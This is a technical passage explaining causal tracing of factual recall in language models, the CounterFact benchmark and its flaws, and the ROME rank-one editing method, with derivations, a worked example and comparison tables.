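| Each adds 2 | 2 / 2 / 4 | 2 / 2 / 4 |
| Either one is enough | 4 / 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 4 |
| B is idle but supplies 3 if A fails | 4 / 0 / 4 | 1 / 0 / 4 |
| Both are necessary | 0 / 0 / 4 | 4 / 4 / 4 |

When either component is enough, restoration makes each look responsible for the entire fact, while corrupting one at a time makes both look irrelevant. When B is a backup for A, corrupting A causes a drop of only 1 point because B compensates, so A looks minor. Restoration identifies A but misses B, because B was inactive in the clean run when its output was recorded. The last row is the case Heimersheim and Nanda warn about, in which an ordinary trace shows no site.

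An experimenter who finds no peak, or several peaks that each recover nearly everything, can repeat the experiment in the other direction and then patch components in pairs. The number of combinations makes this difficult, since GPT-2 XL's 48 MLP layers form 1,128 pairs and about 6.5 billion sets of ten. Meng and colleagues' moving window covers only sets of neighbouring layers, so it would miss two layers at opposite ends of the model that work together.

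### Searching for sets of components

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, avoid testing every combination by turning the choice of components into a gradual adjustment. They give component $i$ a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and set its output to

$$\bar h_i = (1-m_i)\,f_i(\bar g_i) + m_i\,h'_i$$

Here $f_i(\bar g_i)$ is what the component would normally compute from its current input, and $h'_i$ is its output in the corrupted run. A weight of 0 leaves the component's output unchanged, and a weight of 1 replaces it with $h'_i$. For facts, the search therefore starts from a clean run and looks for the set of components whose replacement most lowers the probability of the true object. This is the reverse of Meng and colleagues' restoration.

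Values between 0 and 1 have no meaning as a final answer, but they allow gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, to adjust all the weights together. The search minimises

$$\frac{1}{1+\ell(m)} + \lambda_1\sum_i m_i + \lambda_2\sum_i m_i(1-m_i)$$

where $\ell(m)$ is the measured effect. The term with $\lambda_1$ penalises large sets, and the term with $\lambda_2$ pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. Yan and colleagues start every weight at 0.5 and increase both penalties as the search proceeds. They count a component as selected if its weight is above 0.5, and stop once the set is small enough.

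Most of the tests were about gender bias. In GPT-2 small, changing two attention heads together sometimes had more effect than the sum of their separate effects and sometimes less. Ranking heads individually was still a fair approximation in larger sets. When 10% of GPT-2 medium's heads were selected on one set of sentences, the individually best heads scored 0.191, the new search scored 0.203, and a greedy search, which adds the most useful head at each step, scored 0.208. The greedy search took almost six hours, and the new search took less than two minutes.

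For facts, Yan and colleagues used 200 CounterFact examples and two small models, GPT-2 small and its compressed version, DistilGPT2. Each component was a single number in an MLP layer's output, and GPT-2 small had 9,216 of them. Their search ranked first at every set size. It took about 8 minutes on GPT-2 small, compared with 32 hours for testing each number separately. With sets of up to 10% of the numbers, the best of 1,000 random sets outscored the set of numbers that scored best individually in both models. This would be strong evidence against ranking components one at a time.

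But the scores are hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues define the effect on a fact as the difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, yet they report scores from 2.35 to more than 21,000 and do not explain the discrepancy. Only the running times are usable, along with the ranking if the score still reflects damage to the fact.

Even with a sound score, a set of components that lowers the probability of "Seattle" may do so by disrupting the model's output in general, because the search for facts has no term that protects unrelated answers. When components are redundant, the search is also likely to return one of several equally good sets, and gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best one. Repeating the search from different starting weights and testing the resulting sets on other facts would be a sensible check.

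### Differences between model families

A trace may also look unusual because the experimenter expects GPT-2 XL's pattern in a model that works differently. For example, an experimenter who restored only MLP outputs in a Qwen model would miss the strong early attention effects that Choe and colleagues found there. They tested 100 CounterFact facts that the model under study could complete.

Having few layers can't be the only cause of early attention effects, though Meng and colleagues offer it as one explanation. GPT-2 large, with 36 layers, showed an early attention effect, but GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, with 12 and 24, showed no clear one. The Qwen models also showed the effect as a group, and one of them has 48 layers, as many as GPT-2 XL.

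Restoring and severing attention also gave conflicting results in the smallest DeepSeek model built on Qwen, where severing the attention layer with the most concentrated effect left the indirect effect almost unchanged. In a larger one, with 7 billion parameters, setting outputs to zero gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues attribute the differences between families to architecture, though they say the causes remain unclear. Model families also differ in training data and tokenizer, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of architecture.

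Mixture-of-experts models replace a single MLP layer with a block of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Restoring a block's output therefore doesn't show whether one expert or the whole selected group was responsible. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which selects 8 of 128 experts per block, and Mixtral-8x7B, which selects 2 of 8.

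For each model, they used 128 suitable CounterFact facts to choose a layer and an expert, and another 128 to test those choices. They added noise to the subject and restored clean outputs at the last token of the prompt, first for a complete block and then for one expert. To isolate an expert, they calculated how the block's output would change without it, keeping the router's choices fixed. They then compared the expert with others the router had selected for the same prompt.

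| Held-out result (change in logit difference) | Qwen3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Selected layer | 44 | 19 |
| Gain from restoring the complete block | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Gain from restoring the chosen expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Chosen expert's advantage over other selected experts | 0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, one expert accounted for 51.4% of the block's effect. Its contribution was specific to the fact, since inserting its output from a different fact gave an average change of −0.032. But it never made the true object the top prediction, and it ranked about third on average among the active experts. It therefore contributes often but is not the only site.

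In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other expert the router had selected. The two together beat random pairs by an average of 0.303, so the effect was more clearly tied to the selected pair than to the chosen expert. Testing only single experts would have suggested that the block had no specific site.

Lu and colleagues restored states only at the end of the prompt, so their results provide little evidence about where either model stores facts when it processes the subject. They also required the chosen expert to be active for at least half of the first 128 facts, and an expert that the router selects that often may carry out a general step in producing answers. Qwen3 and Mixtral differ in training, tokenizer and the facts that passed the filters, and Lu and colleagues present them as two case studies, not a controlled comparison of designs.

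### Localised to a range of layers

Despite these exceptions, a defender of the localised view can point to a clear pattern. In Meng and colleagues' traces, averaged across 1,000 facts, the confidence intervals separate the peaks from the rest of the map. If each fact were stored at a random place, averaging would flatten the map. The MLP layers at the last subject token also had strong effects in GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and GPT-NeoX, though at different depths. Some exceptions keep most of the pattern. For Windows Media Player, the decisive MLP effects still occur within the subject's name, but at an earlier token.

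The original hypothesis also requires only a range of middle MLP layers, not a single layer. If neighbouring layers contribute similar amounts, we would expect peaks like those at layers 12, 16 and 20 for the Eiffel Tower, which all fall within a band of nine layers out of 48. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of those layers could store any fact, so redundancy among them would not be surprising.

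This reply is reasonable, but widening the range weakens the claim. Ten layers are already more than a fifth of GPT-2 XL's MLP layers, and including the layer 7 result for Elon Musk would widen the range from 9 layers to 14. If the site may also be at any subject token, and in attention for some models, few traces could contradict the hypothesis.

Researchers can keep the claim testable by fixing the size of the range in advance and comparing the range with other sets of the same size, as Lu and colleagues did with pairs of experts. Meng and colleagues made this comparison for neighbouring MLP layers with a moving window, and windows in the middle of the network had the largest effect at the last subject token. Their method leaves out sets of scattered layers. Yan and colleagues' search could include these sets, but they have applied it to facts only in models with 12 layers or fewer.

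## CounterFact: a test set of false facts

Tracing locates a site whose weights may hold a fact. An experimenter can test this by changing those weights and checking whether the model's answers change. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact for this purpose. Each of its 21,919 records contains a true fact, a false one for an editing method to write into the model, and prompts for checking how far the change extends.

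On their project website, Meng and colleagues say the aim is to separate knowing a fact from saying it. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on new text, can make it repeat that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If the fact has really changed in the model, its output should also have a visitor to the tower travel to Rome, and should still place other Paris attractions in Paris.

### Why the new fact should be false

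In earlier editing tests by De Cao and colleagues and by Mitchell and colleagues, the new answer came from the model's own beam search, which keeps several of the most probable outputs as the model generates text. The editor therefore only had to raise the probability of an answer that was already likely. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) measured how much this helps in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*. Their editor succeeded 97.41% of the time when the target came from the beam search, and 94.46% of the time when the target was the correct answer to a question the model had got wrong. This difference of about 3 percentage points more than doubled the failure rate, from 2.6% to 5.5%.

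Hase and colleagues concluded that researchers should test editors on correcting a model's mistakes, because that is what developers need them for. Meng and colleagues also wanted harder targets, but they chose false ones. A model is less likely to give a false target as its answer before editing, whereas on zsRE, an older benchmark with true targets, GPT-2 XL scored 22.2% before any editing. False targets also make it easier to use one set of records for many models, since each model makes different mistakes. But few people would want to make these edits, and inserting a falsehood that conflicts with everything else the model has learned about a subject may be easier or harder than correcting an error.

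In 22.2% of CounterFact records, unedited GPT-2 XL already gives the false object a higher probability than the true one, even though the false objects are meant to start out unlikely. For GPT-J, the figure is 16.3%. An editing method can pass the main test on these records without changing the model.

The older benchmark, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), was also weak at detecting side effects. It was originally built for extracting facts from text, which *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) treated as answering questions. De Cao and colleagues later used the questions to test editing, and Mitchell and colleagues added a check for side effects by attaching a randomly chosen question to each record. In one record, the edit concerns the year in which the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, entered service, and the question for side effects is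 when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended. The edit could damage much of what the model knows about other tanks without changing that answer.

Meng and colleagues' results show how little this check detects. Every editor they ran on GPT-2 XL scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on the random questions, close to the unedited model's 24.2%. Plain fine-tuning scored 23.2%, but it lowered the score on CounterFact's prompts about similar subjects from 78.1% to 40.4%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because zsRE requires the exact answer and CounterFact only compares two objects, but the difference is large. Hase and colleagues found something similar with their own data. After an edit, 63.5% of the model's predictions about randomly chosen facts stayed the same, compared with 47.9% for other facts about the same subject.

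### Building one record

The facts and prompt templates in CounterFact come from ParaRel. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel to test whether a model gives the same answer when a prompt is reworded. It has 328 templates for 38 relations, an average of 8.63 per relation. Elazar and colleagues started with one template per relation from an older dataset and added correct rewordings from an automatically generated collection. They then found more phrasings in Wikipedia and wrote some themselves, and two more experts corrected the list. When graduate students checked a sample of 156 rewordings, they agreed that 95.5% were paraphrases.

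To build record 1067 of CounterFact, for example, Meng and colleagues started with the ParaRel triple (Gazi University, has its headquarters in, Ankara). They got the false object, Glasgow, by taking a weighted random sample from the objects that ParaRel lists for the same relation. Sampling within the relation usually replaces a city with another city. They then chose one template for the edit, giving the rewrite prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in".

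The paraphrase prompts come from two other templates for the relation. For this record, they are "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in" (the grammatical slip comes from the template) and "Gazi University is headquartered in". If the edit has changed the fact and not only the continuation of one sentence, Glasgow should also be the more likely completion of these prompts.

The neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects with the same true object. Meng and colleagues queried Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects with headquarters in Ankara, put these into the templates and sampled ten of the resulting prompts. The ten include the airline AnadoluJet and the Turkish Red Crescent, and Agricultural Bank appears twice. The right answer to all ten is still Ankara after the edit. For the Eiffel Tower, the same kind of query would return subjects such as the Louvre.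 Meng and colleagues expected the model's internal vectors for such subjects to be close to the vector for the edited subject, so an edit would be most likely to change facts about them by accident.

Meng and colleagues wrote the generation prompts by hand for each relation. These are openings that bring in the fact indirectly, such as "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating". The model continues the text, and the experimenter compares the continuation with reference texts, which are Wikipedia articles about subjects for which the false object is true. For this record, the subjects are organisations that really are headquartered in Glasgow.

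The paper's table of the dataset's composition gives three generation prompts per record, but its appendix gives ten. Both figures seem to be right, since record 1067, which the paper prints in full, has ten prompts with only three different wordings. Meng and colleagues repeat the wordings because the model's continuations are partly random, and they want each wording to have more than one chance to produce relevant text.

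The table's totals also appear to leave out duplicates. It lists 82,650 neighbourhood prompts, but ten per record would make 219,190. The dataset has 20,391 subjects but only 749 objects, and the average of 645 records per relation implies about 34 relations. The Bau Lab download page has Meng and colleagues' records in a 43 MB file from May 2022 and the reference texts in a separate 883 MB file.

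### Scoring an edit

The efficacy score is the share of records for which the edited model gives the false object a higher probability than the true one on the rewrite prompt. The efficacy magnitude is the average difference between the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\mathbb{P}'[o^*] > \mathbb{P}'[o]\}\right], \qquad \mathrm{EM} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{P}'[o^*] - \mathbb{P}'[o]\right]$$

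Here $\mathbb{P}'$ is the edited model's probability, $o$ is the true object, $o^*$ is the false object, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over records. The term $\mathbf{1}\{\ldots\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The paraphrase score and magnitude use the same formulas on the rewordings. The neighbourhood score and magnitude swap $o$ and $o^*$, because the true object should remain more probable than the false one.

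| Measure | Prompts | Preferred object | Unedited GPT-2 XL: score | Unedited GPT-2 XL: magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The rewrite prompt | False | 22.2% | −4.8 points |
| Paraphrase | Two rewordings | False | 24.7% | −5.0 points |
| Neighbourhood | Ten prompts about similar subjects | True | 78.1% | 5.0 points |

The magnitudes matter because an edit can pass the comparison without changing what the model would write. Suppose that after an edit, the model gives "Glasgow" a probability of 2%, "Ankara" 1%, and "the" 60%. The edit counts as a success, but the most likely next word is "the". The magnitude of 1 percentage point shows how weak the result is. If "Glasgow" had 95% and "Ankara" 1%, the edit would also count as one success, but its magnitude would be 94 points.

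Meng and colleagues combine the efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores into an overall score using the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals. On GPT-2 XL, their editing method ROME scored 100.0, 96.4 and 75.4:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{100.0} + \frac{1}{96.4} + \frac{1}{75.4}} = \frac{3}{0.01000 + 0.01037 + 0.01326} \approx 89.2$$

The ordinary average of these scores is 90.6, so using the harmonic mean makes little difference here, but it makes a large difference when one score is very low. An editor with scores of 100, 100 and 10 would have an ordinary average of 70 but a harmonic mean of 25. This prevents an editor from getting a high overall score by making the model answer "Glasgow" to everything.

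The unedited model has a neighbourhood score of only 78.1, so a score of 75.4 after editing is a net fall of 2.7 points and doesn't mean that the edit damaged a quarter of the similar facts. On GPT-2 XL, an editor that had perfect efficacy and paraphrase scores and changed no neighbouring predictions would have an overall score of about 91.5, so 89.2 is only about 2.3 points below the practical maximum.

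The remaining two measures apply to the text that the model generates. Fluency is a weighted average of the entropies of the text's two-word and three-word sequences:

$$-\sum_k f(k)\,\log_2 f(k)$$

where $f(k)$ is the relative frequency of sequence $k$. If the model writes "medicine medicine medicine medicine", there is only one two-word sequence, with a frequency of 1, and the entropy is 0. Four different sequences that occur equally often would give 2. The measure detects repetition but not text that is varied and nonsensical. In one comparison, ROME and a constrained form of fine-tuning had almost identical fluency scores (621.9 and 621.4), yet human raters tended to find ROME's text less fluent.

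Consistency measures the cosine similarity between the generated text and the reference texts, with each text represented as a list of word weights. A word has a higher weight if it is frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. For Gazi University, generated text scores well if it shares the vocabulary of articles about Glasgow organisations. Word order doesn't affect the score, so a passage that denied any connection between the university and Glasgow could also score well.

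### Facts that the model doesn't know

When a model doesn't know that Gazi University is in Ankara, an edit adds a fact instead of replacing one. CounterFact uses the same records for every model and doesn't check whether the model knows each fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a later study by Peter Hase and colleagues, gives an idea of how many records are affected. According to the Ecosyste.ms page for its code, the tracing experiments took the first 2,000 records and kept the 652 whose prompts the model completed correctly, or about a third. Some of those correct answers may be guesses or shortcuts, as PRISM's filters suggest.

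Testing only the facts a model already recalls correctly makes the results easier to interpret but harder to compare across models, since the set of facts differs for each one. The filter may also leave mostly famous subjects. A researcher comparing two models could report results for the facts that both recall correctly as well as for each model's own set.

### Records with more than one right answer

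The scores assume that each fact has a single correct object. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) examined the ParaRel relations that are supposed to meet this condition and found many exceptions. For example, ParaRel lists both Sony and Nintendo as the producer of the SNES-CD. Of the 900 entries for official languages, 280 were duplicates, so they dropped the relation. They also found answers that overlap, such as "Glasgow" and "Scotland" for a person's birthplace.

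CounterFact has similar problems. Examples appear in Hugging Face's *counterfact tracing*, a copy of all 21,919 records that keeps only the parts needed for tracing. One record gives Beirut as the twin city of Lyon and Manila as the false object, although a city can have many twins. Another gives "soccer" as the true sport of the Austrian player Andreas Ivanschitz and "football" as the false one. The edit counts as a success if the edited model prefers "football", but the model may only have switched from American to British usage.

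Ambiguous words also cause problems. One record changes what the musician Frank Jakobsen plays to "pastoral", meaning a type of music. The prompt doesn't make that meaning clear, and in Meng and colleagues' examples the edited models wrote about pastoral landscapes or grazing livestock.

In other records, the subject's name contains the answer, as in "Nokia N9". Hagström and colleagues found that this was true of more than 20% of the facts in nine ParaRel relations. One CounterFact record changes the developer of the Ferrari F40 to Microsoft. The prompt still contains the word "Ferrari", which may make this edit harder than others. It may also make the neighbourhood test too easy, because the model can copy the maker's name from the prompt even if the edit has damaged its memory of who made the car.

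### Extending the comparisons and the wording

All the probability scores compare two objects and ignore the rest of the vocabulary, so they don't show whether an edited model would choose a third answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) instead presents the edited fact as a multiple-choice question, with the true object, the false object and two other wrong answers that a language model wrote for that question. If an edit only suppresses "Ankara", the model might choose one of the extra answers. The question also tests whether the edit works in a new format, so a failure could mean either that the edit only suppressed the original answer or that it didn't carry over to multiple choice.

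The prompts are short English sentences that name the subject and stop just before the object. A model could therefore pass the paraphrase test but fail when a user describes Gazi University without naming it, or asks about it in Turkish. Some of the templates are also poor English. ParaRel uses "died at" with cities, and CounterFact includes "Charles Alfred Pillsbury expired at", with Minneapolis as the answer. Hagström and colleagues found that unnatural wording affected the consistency of every model they tested, so an edited model may fail the paraphrase test partly because of the template.

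Several later datasets add new wordings of the prompts. According to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), Multi-CounterFact includes paraphrase prompts that begin with unrelated text. *RARE* (2026) uses a language model to write five new prompts for each of 200 randomly chosen records. Each prompt must name the subject, end just before the answer and contain neither object. The last condition keeps the prompt from revealing the answer. Because every prompt names the subject, the new prompts still don't test descriptions that leave out the name.

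Later work has revised the neighbourhood prompts in particular. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) introduces CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement before each of these prompts. For record 1067, the model would be given the statement that Gazi University has its headquarters in Glasgow, followed by a prompt about AnadoluJet to complete. The correct answer is still Ankara, but the added statement draws attention to Glasgow.

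CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts also leave out other facts about the edited subject. They can show that the model now places AnadoluJet in Glasgow, but not that it has changed the year Gazi University was founded. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) combines CounterFact with a Wikidata-based set that covers such attributes, with 1,683 facts in total. Such a test requires a decision about which attributes an edit should leave unchanged. If an edit changes the chemist Carl Bosch's citizenship from German to Canadian, his birthplace might reasonably change too, but his gender should not. The paper uses GPT-4 to remove questions whose answers the edit could legitimately affect, so the test depends partly on GPT-4's judgement.

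### Comparing results from different subsets

CounterFact is still in regular use, and *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) treats it and zsRE as established benchmarks. But papers reporting CounterFact scores may have used quite different records. Meng and colleagues tested editors on 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J, and Sen Sharma and colleagues used the first 2,000 for Mamba and Pythia. *REACT* (2025) divides the dataset into 10,000 records for training an editor, 1,919 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

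The size of the subset affects how precisely editors can be compared. An efficacy score of 75% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 200 independent records, and about 1 point with 7,500. When an editor is trained on part of CounterFact, the training and test records share templates and many of the 749 objects. The editor could learn features of the format that wouldn't help it with facts from elsewhere, so it also needs a test on another dataset.

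## Writing a false fact into one layer with ROME

Meng and colleagues used CounterFact to test ROME (rank-one model editing), which writes a false fact into a model by changing one weight matrix in one middle MLP layer. The method follows from their hypothesis that facts are localised in the model.

### Knowledge neurons

An earlier method tried to edit facts through units much smaller than a matrix. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a model that fills in the missing word in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Their version has 12 MLP layers, each with 3,072 neurons between its two matrices. To score a neuron, they raised it from zero to its normal value $\bar w$ in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability $P$ of the correct answer responded:

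$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. They then dropped any neuron that did not recur across most rewordings of the fact, because such a neuron probably responds to the phrasing. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. The number is small partly because they adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average was between two and five.

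Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The first result is less informative than it looks, because the selection already favours neurons whose removal lowers this probability. As the formula is written, the integral equals the probability with the neuron at its normal value minus the probability with the neuron at zero. A test on sentences from the web is better evidence. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 when the sentence contained both the subject and the hidden object, and 0.019 when Dai and colleagues had searched for the subject alone.

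"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" edited each fact in BERT by changing the value vectors of about four neurons. The edit subtracted the old answer's word embedding from these vectors and added eight times the new answer's. This made the new answer BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, while editing random neurons never did this. The paper presented the result as a proof of concept.

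### Finding the key and the value

ROME treats the layer's whole second matrix, $W$, as a key-value memory. In GPT-2 XL, a key is the list of 6,400 neuron activations at one token, and a value is the vector of 1,600 numbers that the layer outputs. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) had applied this view to networks that generate images.

The first step in moving the Space Needle to Paris is to find the key that stands for the subject. The experimenter runs the model on a text that ends with "Space Needle" and records the neuron activations at the last subject token. Because earlier words affect these activations, Meng and colleagues put different random prefixes $x_j$ before the subject $s$ and averaged the results:

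$$k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The paper's main text describes 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but its appendix describes 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. Removing the prefixes lowered ROME's overall CounterFact score on GPT-2 XL from 89.2 to 86.1, but using more or longer ones made almost no difference.

The key identifies only the subject, so the value has to carry both the relation and the false object. In the second step, the experimenter leaves the weights alone and searches for a vector $z$ which, as the layer's output at the last subject token, makes the model answer "Paris". The search minimises

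$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log \mathbb{P}_{z}\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\mathbb{P}_{z}[x \mid p'] \,\|\, \mathbb{P}[x \mid p']\right)$$

where $\mathbb{P}_z$ is the model's output with $z$ in place, $\mathbb{P}$ is its normal output, $o^*$ is the false object and $p$ is the edit prompt. The first term is small when "Paris" is probable after every prefix.

The second term uses another prompt, $p'$, of the form "Space Needle is a". It penalises any change in how the model continues that prompt, so the edited model should still describe the Space Needle as a tower after relocating it to Paris. The penalty is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call "essence drift". The appendix gives it a weight $\lambda$ of 100. The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early once the total falls to 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for "Paris"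 if the penalty is zero.

### Changing the matrix

The third step changes $W$ so that the subject's key returns the new value. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in the memory and the columns of $V$ their values. The derivation assumes that $W$ is the best fit to these pairs, meaning that it minimises $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

The new matrix $\hat W$ should fit the old pairs as closely as possible while mapping the new key exactly to the new value, so that $\hat W k = v$. This is a least-squares problem with a constraint, and a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ brings the constraint into the quantity to minimise:

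$$L = \tfrac12\|\hat W K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^\top(\hat W k - v)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives

$$\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation removes $V$. If we write $C$ for $KK^\top$, what remains is

$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top$$

Putting this into $\hat W k = v$ determines $\Lambda$:

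$$\Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The numerator is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer currently returns. The update multiplies a column of 1,600 numbers by a row of 6,400, so 8,000 numbers determine the change to all 10.24 million weights in the matrix. Such a matrix has rank one, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

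The derivation starts by assuming that $W$ was fit to a list of facts, which training doesn't explicitly do. *CoRect* (2026) reaches the same solution without this assumption, by looking for the matrix that changes the layer's outputs least, on average, over keys from ordinary text. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that MEMIT, a later method for editing many facts together, replaces the exact constraint with a least-squares one.

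$C$ records which keys are common. Nobody has a list of all the keys in the memory, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 activation vectors collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. The sample included every kind of token, not only subject names. An average over the sample works as well as a sum, because multiplying $C$ by a constant doesn't change the update.

The effect of $C$ is easiest to see in what happens to some other key $k'$. The layer's output for it changes by

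$$(v - Wk)\cdot\frac{(C^{-1}k)^\top k'}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

Every output therefore moves in the same direction, and the fraction, which is 1 for the edited key, determines how far. For an edit to carry over to a rewording, the Space Needle's key in the new sentence should give a fraction close to 1. The keys of other Seattle landmarks should give fractions close to 0, so that their outputs barely change. The inverse of $C$ reduces the weight of directions that many keys share, so the edit depends more on what is unusual about the subject's key.

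A ROME edit can fail if the subject's key varies with the surrounding words. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) suggests that this is why edits to higher layers fail more often on reworded prompts, and supports the idea by comparing subject keys from original and reworded prompts in GPT-J.

### A worked update

A memory with two-number keys is small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose it contains the key $(1,0)$ twice and the key $(0,1)$ once, and returns every key unchanged. Then

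$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

We want the key $k = (1,1)$ to return $v = (3,1)$. At present it returns $(1,1)$, so the difference is $(2,0)$. The other ingredients are

$$C^{-1}k = \left(\tfrac12,\,1\right), \qquad (C^{-1}k)^\top k = \tfrac12 + 1 = \tfrac32, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{(2,0)}{3/2} = \left(\tfrac43,\,0\right)$$

and the new matrix is

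$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac43\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac53&\tfrac43\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $(1,1)$ gives $(3,1)$, as required. The output for the more common key $(1,0)$ moves by 2/3, from $(1,0)$ to $(5/3,0)$. The output for the rarer key $(0,1)$ moves twice as far, by 4/3.

Without $C$, the smallest possible change to the matrix would move both outputs by 1, and the squared changes over the three stored keys would sum to 3. ROME's sum is lower, $2\cdot(2/3)^2 + (4/3)^2 \approx 2.67$, because it moves the output for the common key less, although it moves the output for the rare key more. In a language model, an edit may therefore disturb rare subjects more than common words, and an average over ordinary text would barely show this.

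### Scores on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues applied ROME to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near the centre of the MLP effect in their traces. The table shows results on 7,500 CounterFact records, with a separate edit for each record.

| Editor | Overall | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
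| Plain fine-tuning | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 35.6 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

Plain fine-tuning scores lower than ROME on neighbourhood because it trains one MLP matrix until the false object becomes probable, and nothing in its objective preserves facts about other subjects. Constrained fine-tuning limits how much each weight can change. This protects similar subjects much better, but the edit carries over to fewer than half of the rewordings.

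MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, is a separate network trained in advance to turn the training signal from one example into a change in the weights. It scores lower than ROME on both rewordings and similar subjects. Training it on CounterFact raised its paraphrase score to 97.0 but reduced its neighbourhood score to 5.5, meaning that the edited model gave the false object a higher probability than the true one for almost every similar subject.

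Knowledge Neurons mostly fails to insert the false fact, raising efficacy only from 22.2 to 28.7. Its neighbourhood score is high mainly because the edit has so little effect, yet the edit still lowers fluency from 626.6 to 570.4. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the method, because Dai and colleagues developed it for BERT, while Meng and colleagues tested it on GPT models using another group's implementation with its default settings.

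ROME also led on 2,000 records with GPT-J, scoring 91.5 against 68.7 for constrained fine-tuning, the next best method. On reworded prompts in the older zsRE benchmark, it did worse than MEND and a similar editor, which had been trained on zsRE's own data. ROME needs no such training and takes about two seconds per edit on GPT-2 XL. The trained editors take about a tenth of a second per edit, after hours or days of preparation.

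ROME uses random prefixes, a penalty for essence drift and the matrix $C$, while the fine-tuning methods use none of these. ROME's higher scores could come from these safeguards as much as from a correct account of where facts are stored, so the table is better evidence that ROME is a good editor than that layer 18 stores facts.

The size of the lead also depends on the scoring. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reports another comparison on GPT-2 XL and CounterFact. ROME's edits carried over to 46.7% of rewordings, compared with 58.3% for plain fine-tuning, but ROME was better at leaving other facts alone, scoring 95.9% against 77.6%. Averaging these two scores with the success rate on the edit itself put ROME only about two points ahead. The test was probably stricter than the one in the table above, since the unedited model scored 0% on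 the edit prompts, compared with 22.2% in the table.

### What edited models write

Meng and colleagues also compared longer texts. In one example, they used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Given two prompts that didn't mention medicine, the edited model wrote that Curie collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and credited Curie with the first vaccine. It still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy and astrophysics, as it had before the edit.

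The other editors failed in ways that match their scores:

- Plain fine-tuning gave Curie a physician as a friend, but moved Millikan's work to the human mind.
- After constrained fine-tuning, Curie developed vaccines in one text and discovered radium in another.
- MEND left Curie working with a physicist in one text, yet gave Millikan a career in medicine.

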